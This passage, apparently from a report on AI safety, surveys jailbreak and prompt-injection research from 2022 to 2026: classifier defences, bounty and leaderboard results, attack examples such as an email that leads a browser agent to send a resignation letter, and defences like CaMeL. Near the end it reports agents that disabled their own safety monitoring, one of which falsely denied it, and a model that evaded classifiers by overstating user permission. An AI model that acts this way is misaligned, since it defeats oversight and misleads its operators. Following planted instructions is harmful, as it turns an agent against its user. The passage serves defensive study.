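Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all harmful requests in a subject area. The attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When the researchers required about the same detail as an unprotected model, the best attacker got six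 answers.

One report looked like a successful attack, but it resulted from a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. An attacker could therefore have beaten the system without evading the classifier.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A second version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, refused far fewer. In an automated test using jailbreaks that were not in the training data, a model protected by this version refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

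These results are impressive, but the strongest evidence of robustness and the evidence of low overhead come from different versions. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, while the figures of 95%, 0.38 points and 23.7% were measured on the practical version.

### Checking the reply together with the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two further kinds of attack, which exploited a gap between the two classifiers in the design. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that the reply looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the request.

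Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which scores the reply in the context of the whole conversation. It made attacks harder but cost about 50% more to run than the older pair. The team then cut the cost by running a cheap check on everything and sending only suspicious conversations to the expensive classifier. If the cheap check costs $c_1$ per conversation, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and a share $f$ of conversations goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

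$$c_1 + f c_2$$

In the first version, the initial classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of conversations on to it. Average compute was therefore $0.33 + 0.10$, or about 43% of what running the second classifier on every conversation would have used.

The final version replaced the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's activations. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. It passed 5.5% of conversations to the remaining classifier, which reduced the average compute overhead to about 5.5%, an eighth of the previous figure. For those conversations, the system combined the probe's score with the classifier's.

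The probe also made the system more robust. Its scores matched the external classifier's less closely than a second external classifier's would have, so it was more likely to catch what the first classifier missed. This fits the earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues that a model's activations can still indicate harm after the model has stopped refusing. The probe let Anthropic use that information without relying on the model to refuse.

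The team compared the designs by counting high-risk flaws, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | High-risk flaws | Attack attempts | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
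| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is clear, but the evidence that each design was more robust than the last is weaker because testers found so few flaws. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 flaws on average, with a 12% chance of finding at most one. Cunningham and colleagues compared the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement probably didn't come from the new architecture.

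Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found only one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. This doesn't prove that none exists. The paid attackers had also found none in the two-stage version, but experts outside the scheme later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### How long experts needed

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product. The UK AI Security Institute has tested many companies' systems, and by December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. The jailbroken systems answered requests for forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would have.

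However, jailbreaking had come to require much more effort. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first with a publicly known method. The second took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new method. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

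That comparison covers only two models, in one of the best-defended subject areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, put the effort needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with publicly available weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. People who download the weights can switch off both the refusals and any separate classifier, and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded.

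More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. When the institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). The institute attributed most of the differences to how much work companies had put into their defences. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can decode text that its monitoring system can't.

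The research nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that OpenAI's GPT-5 was better protected against weapons-related requests than the company's earlier o3 model. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that attacks had become more difficult, but that users could still sometimes obtain harmful output by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

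Attackers could also regain the advantage quickly. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic published its new classifiers, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generated universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The American think tank CNAS (2026) treated the two announcements as part of the same contest, in which defences had made real progress by January and more powerful attacks followed soon afterwards.

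### Passing requests to a weaker model

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a model with exceptional hacking ability. Less than three months earlier, the company had decided that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small number of trusted partners could use, but different safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In its launch post, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, the company promised to tell users whenever this happened.

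Refusal training relies on the same model that could help with harm to refuse, so a user who gets past the refusal can use all of the model's abilities. With Fable 5, classifiers determine whether the stronger model answers. If they send a request to Opus 4.8, the attacker can try to jailbreak that model too, but would gain only what Opus 4.8 can provide. This limits access to the abilities that are new in Fable 5, but adds no protection against harm that Opus 4.8 could already help with, so Opus 4.8 still needs its own safeguards.

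The design also makes false alarms less costly. Suppose a request has probability $p$ of being harmful, a missed harmful request costs $H$, and blocking a harmless one costs $F$. Blocking is worthwhile when $pH > (1-p)F$, so the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{F}{F+H}$$

If $H$ is 99 and $F$ is 1, the system should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If an answer from a good older model reduces $F$ to 0.1, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, so it makes sense for a developer to block many more requests.

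Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says it is larger than for any of Anthropic's earlier models. The biology filter was also very broad at first. Anthropic later explained that it would otherwise have had to delay the release until it had a more precise filter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when a journalist asked "What is protein?", the question went to the weaker model, but a few days later it no longer did.

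The launch post, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes, reported that over 95% of sessions had no fallback. But that average covers every kind of use and doesn't show how often a biologist or security engineer received the weaker model's answers. The fallback also complicated independent testing, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were measuring.

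The first attacks on Fable 5 had mixed results. SecurityWeek reported that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to SC Media, testers at the UK AI Security Institute had a jailbreak within a few hours that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days they could get the model to take several malicious actions in a row, but not to complete a long attack. The institute warned that these were interim results from a short test, and that the times did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models.

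Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, tested older jailbreaks for the security company 0DIN. Of the jailbreaks 0DIN already knew, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The decline is encouraging, but known jailbreaks are the easiest for a developer to train against. Hall expected the number for Fable 5 to rise once people had more time to test the model.

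### The same attacks on four models

Because companies test their own systems in different ways, their results are hard to compare. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same set of attacks on four leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled the attacks from 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by experts. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, four concerning weapons and the fifth cyberattacks.

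| Model | Universal jailbreaks, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, of 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For two of the four, the problem seen in 2022 largely remained. Anyone with the right software and a few hundred dollars could have found a jailbreak that worked on most requests in a dangerous area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) pointed out that an attacker who fails with one model can try another, so strong safeguards at two companies do little to stop someone who can use a third company's model for the same purpose.

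Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations of techniques is good evidence that they are rare, but up to about 0.3% of such combinations could still work. Timm and colleagues also left out any method that adjusts the attack based on a model's replies, such as the automated technique the UK AI Security Institute had announced in February and the trial and error people had used on ChatGPT. The test therefore shows how well the models resisted new combinations of familiar techniques, but not how long they would hold out against someone studying them.

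Developers also protected some subjects better than others. Experts found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas.

### What counts as a successful attack

All these results depend on what the testers counted as success. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the judgment of harm to an automatic evaluator.

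To see whether this mattered, they gave eight evaluators the same 1,040 replies, which two Llama models had written under an automated attack. One evaluator searched for phrases typical of refusals, and others were trained classifiers or language models with written criteria. A human judge found that the attack had succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama-2 and 5.0% on Llama-3. One classifier's figures were 4.4% and 1.9%, and another's were 3.5% and 7.7%, so which model appeared more vulnerable depended on the classifier. The scoring rule could matter just as much. When a language model rated harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, but counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

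Large differences were more reliable than small ones. According to all eight evaluators, Arditi and colleagues' method of erasing the refusal direction inside the models was far more effective than the automated attack, by margins of 58 to 91 percentage points. Anthropic's improvement from 14% to over 95% is therefore unlikely to be a product of the scoring method, but a difference of a few points between two models could be.

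Researchers also have to decide how many requests a jailbreak must work on. Wei and colleagues had counted a single answer on the forbidden topic as a success, while Anthropic's 2025 contest required answers to all ten questions. A jailbreak with an independent 80% chance of working on each of ten questions would work on at least eight of them 68% of the time, but on all ten only 11% of the time. The stricter rule makes sense if making a weapon requires many correct steps, but it excludes jailbreaks that reveal only the one step an attacker was missing.

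Finally, an answer may not help anyone. Some judges check only whether the model did as it was told, while others check whether the output could cause harm. Wan and colleagues found that even with written criteria, a judge often lacks the knowledge to tell whether an answer is correct. Anthropic's crowdworkers had already faced this problem in 2022. Jailbreaking can also make a model less competent. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the disguises used against their classifiers to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the safeguards this way may receive confident but wrong instructions.

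Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic withdrew the model from all users until 1 July. It then tested weaker models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all of them, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. By that measure, the attack had given nobody a new ability, though it had bypassed a safeguard. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique over 99% of the time, but it also flagged ordinary programming work more often.

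Anthropic later drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. The score depends on how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for, and how easy it is to find and use. For example, a jailbreak that revealed a famous software flaw before anyone knew about it would be serious, but the same output today would score 0 because every security scanner detects that flaw.

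This is a more useful question than whether a model ever broke a rule, but developers can answer it in self-serving ways. When the hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, its developer told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the model's core safeguards and provide meaningful help with a high-risk activity. By that standard, most of the ChatGPT jailbreaks of 2022 would not have counted either. Developers have a reason to set a high bar for what counts as a failure of their own systems, so it matters that outsiders can test those systems and publish their findings.

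### More expensive, but not impossible

Redwood's researchers had proposed judging a system by how long it takes to find a new failure. By that measure, resistance to jailbreaks clearly improved, at least for the best-defended companies and subjects. The UK AI Security Institute argued that even imperfect safeguards can give governments and companies time to prepare, by keeping a dangerous ability from most people until cheaper models without such protection catch up.

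Much of the improvement came from safeguards that developers built around the models, so it is weaker evidence that the models themselves had become safer. Strong safeguards can make a system hard to misuse even when the model's refusal training has got slightly worse. In a later system card, Anthropic reported finding no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but the underlying model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

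No amount of testing has guaranteed that a model will resist every jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it was "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully resistant, and aimed instead to find the serious jailbreaks before criminals did. Jan Leike had expected much the same in early 2023, when he was at OpenAI. He later moved to Anthropic and worked on both generations of its classifiers.

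## 2023 to 2026: prompt injection once models could act

The GPT-3 applications that people hijacked in September 2022 could only produce text, so the damage was mostly embarrassment. In 2023 developers began connecting language models to tools that search an inbox, open web pages or send messages. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, described how this works. The developer tells the model to write a line in a special format when it needs a tool such as email search. An ordinary program scans the model's output for these lines, runs the search and puts the results into the model's next prompt.

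Commands that an attacker writes in the special format are easy for a program to filter out, but a plain-English request to delete some emails is not. If the model treats that request as coming from its user, it will write the command itself.

### Instructions that arrive in an email or web page

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could plant instructions in material that an application was likely to retrieve, which they called indirect prompt injection. Most people had assumed until then that an attacker would type into the model directly. The attack worked on Microsoft's GPT-4-powered Bing chatbot, code-completion tools, and test applications that the researchers had built.

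In the notation used for the 2022 attacks, the model now computes

$$P(X \mid I \oplus u \oplus d)$$

where $I$ is the developer's instruction, $u$ is the user's request and $d$ is a document that the application has fetched. The attacker controls only $d$, which the user may never read. The output $X$ may be a command to a tool.

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) warned that indirect attacks could do much more damage than direct ones, by stealing private information or spreading the hostile instructions to other documents. Even without a tool for sending messages, a model could leak private data by putting it into the web address of an image, as Willison pointed out. When the application displays the image, it requests that address from the attacker's server and so delivers the data, without the user clicking anything.

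OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack from the company's own tests of Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. The attack was an email with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while working on the request and sent the resignation letter.

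### Training a model to rank instructions by source

In 2022 OpenAI's models had no training in whose instructions took priority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt at OpenAI to train this. The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then text from tools, such as search results. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with those above it. If it conflicts, the model should ignore it, or refuse if it cannot otherwise continue. For example, a chatbot that sells cars should agree to speak Spanish but not to sell a car for a dollar.

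The researchers needed training examples of both kinds.

- **Compatible instructions.** A language model wrote requests with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish. The researchers split each request up and placed the parts at different levels of the ranking. The correct answer was still the complete poem.
- **Conflicting instructions.** A language model wrote attacks, and the correct answer was usually whatever the model would have written if it had never seen the attack.

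For web browsing, they used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model that inserted instructions into search results. If $d$ is the original search result and $d_a$ is the same result with an attack inserted, the training in effect aims for

$$P_\theta(X \mid I \oplus u \oplus d_a) \approx P(X \mid I \oplus u \oplus d)$$

This reverses the context distillation that Askell and colleagues used in 2021, because the model learns to behave as if it hadn't read some of the text in its input.

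They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version fine-tuned without them. Robustness improved on every main test, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on attacks they had excluded from the training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. General abilities stayed about the same. Explaining the ranking in the system message without the training helped much less.

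The training also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks and innocent questions about its system message. Wallace and colleagues didn't expect this to matter much in ordinary use.

The gains on unfamiliar attacks are better evidence than Sandoval and colleagues had for their tags, which they tested only on a known kind of attack. But Wallace and colleagues still used fixed sets of attacks, so no attacker studied the trained model and adapted to it. They thought the model was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

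They had also simplified the problem by training the model to ignore every instruction it found on a web page, but users don't always want that. One of Willison's examples of a useful request was to update a to-do list with the action items from a colleague's email. The assistant has to act on some of the requests in the email and ignore any the colleague had no right to make, and it can't tell them apart by their source alone.

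*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reported that no published method had gone beyond three or four levels of hierarchy. Two years after OpenAI's paper, it still described models' failure to separate instructions from data as a vulnerability in nearly every setting where developers used the models.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

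Willison's April 2023 proposal assumed that attacks on the model would sometimes succeed. It gives the tools to a privileged model that never reads untrusted text, and has a quarantined model without tools read that text. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows.

1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it under the name `VAR1`.
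2. The controller does so, without showing the privileged model the contents.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of `VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores its summary as `VAR2`.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to display `VAR2` to the user.

A hostile email can ruin the quarantined model's summary, but its words never reach the privileged model, which can delete things. The quarantined model may pass the privileged model only output that the controller can check, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

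Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through would undo the protection. An attacker could also use the summary to trick the user, for example into pasting encoded private data into a website.

An attacker can also corrupt the data without changing the plan. Suppose a user wants to send a report to the address given in an email. The privileged model correctly plans to send it to the address in `VAR2`, but the email has made the quarantined model put the attacker's address there. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, deals with this kind of attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL's privileged model writes a plan based only on the user's request. A special interpreter then runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data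 came from, and checks a security policy before every use of a tool. A policy might forbid sending a confidential file to an address from a stranger's email.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, with little change in the number of tasks completed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also judged it far more secure than defences that repeat the user's request or mark untrusted text, with a fairly small loss of usefulness.

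CaMeL is still hard to use in a company. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) noted that its plans are written in a restricted form of Python, which keeps features that make a plan difficult to analyse before running it. The paper recommended a simpler language designed for security. It also explained that CaMeL adds a check missing from ordinary sandboxing, which restricts a program's access to the rest of a computer system. A sandbox that allows email can't distinguish a legitimate message from one that an attacker has caused, while CaMeL can check where the contents and the recipient came from.

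Other designs gain security by limiting what the system can do. In one that Willison described in 2025, an agent looks for this month's invoices and forwards them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no. A hostile file can still cause a wrong answer, so that it is wrongly included or left out, but it can't pass instructions to the rest of the system. According to the paper that collected these designs, quoted in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, general-purpose agents were unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depended on current language models.

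Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the same idea into a guideline for developers. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant with all three properties can read a hostile message, collect the user's private correspondence and send it to the attacker. Removing any one property prevents this attack. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send messages only to approved recipients. An agent may also change which properties it has partway through. It could start by browsing the web, then permanently give up outside communication before opening internal files.

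The drawback is that people want email assistants because they have all three properties. For such cases, Meta recommended that a person approve the agent's actions. Willison had already objected in 2023 that approving everything defeats the purpose of an assistant, and that users would soon click "OK" without reading. Meta acknowledged both problems, listing blind approval as a way its rule could fail and noting that human approval is poorly suited to background tasks. It reported no tests of the rule. Its argument was that an attack can't use an ability the agent doesn't have, which holds as long as developers have correctly identified what the agent can do.

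### Retesting defences against attackers who adapt

Many published defences had looked almost perfect, but most of their creators had tested them on fixed collections of old attacks or with weak automated searches for new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 of these defences. The 12 covered both jailbreaks and prompt injection, and their methods ranged from extra instructions to adversarial training.

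The researchers chose the type of attack they thought most likely to beat each defence. Some attacks used reinforcement learning or other automated searches that proposed an attack, scored the result and tried again, and others relied on people. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. The original evaluations of the majority had found success rates near zero. As with DeepMind's Gopher chatbot, the measured rate depended on how hard the testers searched for weaknesses.

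Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how much effort it took. The 90% figure therefore doesn't mean that nine out of ten ordinary attacks would work. The researchers also tested each defence alone, whereas a company would normally combine several. Still, their result gives good reason to distrust a low score on a published list of attacks when that score is a developer's only evidence.

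Adaptive attacks of this kind are a smaller threat to limits enforced by ordinary software. If a program blocks sending files to unknown addresses, rewording the hostile email will not lift the block. The attacker has to find a gap in the policy or deceive the person who approves exceptions.

### Two verdicts on whether it can be fixed

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an adaptive attacker against the browser agent in Atlas. The attacker could test a draft attack in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see, before settling on a final version. It found attacks that led the agent through tens or hundreds of harmful steps. OpenAI then trained the agent against these attacks and strengthened the surrounding safeguards.

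OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to online scams. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that experts called the risks "a feature not a bug". OpenAI aimed to make attacks increasingly difficult and expensive, and advised users to stay logged out of websites when they could, check what the agent asked them to confirm, and avoid broad instructions such as telling it to decide how to handle their email.

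Two weeks earlier David C had reached a similar conclusion for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and wrote that language models might be the wrong choice for any system where the remaining risk was unacceptable. He warned security teams about products advertised as stopping prompt injection altogether.

He endorsed a rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A model that reads email from strangers should be able to do only what its owner would let a stranger do. He also recommended logging failed attempts to use tools, because attackers usually have to practise. He feared that without such precautions there would be a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused before developers adopted safer defaults.

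OpenAI and David C agreed that the risk would remain. An agent that can use any website is valuable because it has few restrictions, so OpenAI relied heavily on making the model harder to fool. David C wanted developers to concentrate on restrictions that don't depend on the model. His approach is safer where it can be applied, but following it strictly would rule out much of what Atlas was meant to do.

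### Attack rates in 2026

The prompt injection success rates reported in Anthropic's 2026 system cards fell sharply over a few months. The figures below come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card, and Digital Applied (2026), which covered the Claude Fable 5 card.

| Setting | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer, one attempt | Opus 4.6: 17.8% | Mythos Preview: 0.43% |
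| Browsing, no safeguards | Opus 4.6: 80.4% | Mythos Preview: 0.7% |
| Browsing, with safeguards | Opus 4.6: 7.4% | Mythos Preview: 0% |
| Coding, adaptive attacks | Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Fable 5: 0.41% |

The improvement in browsing is too large to be due to chance, but the low rates are imprecise. The 0.7% rate is one success in 148, so the true rate could be almost 4%. In June Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan, though it was broadly comparable to earlier models in agentic safety tests overall.

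VentureBeat reported that repeated attempts raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 from 17.8% to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or to 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success would be almost certain after about 20. The reported rates were lower, which suggests that attacks never worked in some test situations but worked quickly in others. The same model blocked all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a single rate for a model can mislead a company that uses it differently.

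An attacker can also target many people's agents once each. At a success rate of 0.43% per attempt, hostile text that reached 10,000 agents would be expected to take over about 43 of them.

### Misread permission with no attacker

In October 2026 OpenAI described two agents that had weakened its safety monitoring during routine programming work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then interpreted ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One later falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the behavior might be a harmless kind of over-persistence but had no "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that the company hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions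 too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

The agents' instructions came from people entitled to give them, but the agents interpreted them too broadly. As in prompt injection, the agents did something their operators had not authorised, though nobody had planted any text. Ranking instructions by source wouldn't have helped, since the source was legitimate, and tracking the origin of data might not have helped either.

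Restricting the agents' access so that they had no permission to change the monitor would have prevented them from switching it off. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), published two months before the disclosure, had warned that a valid login doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised.

A model can get better at resisting prompt injection and still work around safety controls. In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reported that it was the company's most robust model yet on an outside test of indirect prompt injection. The card also reported that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.
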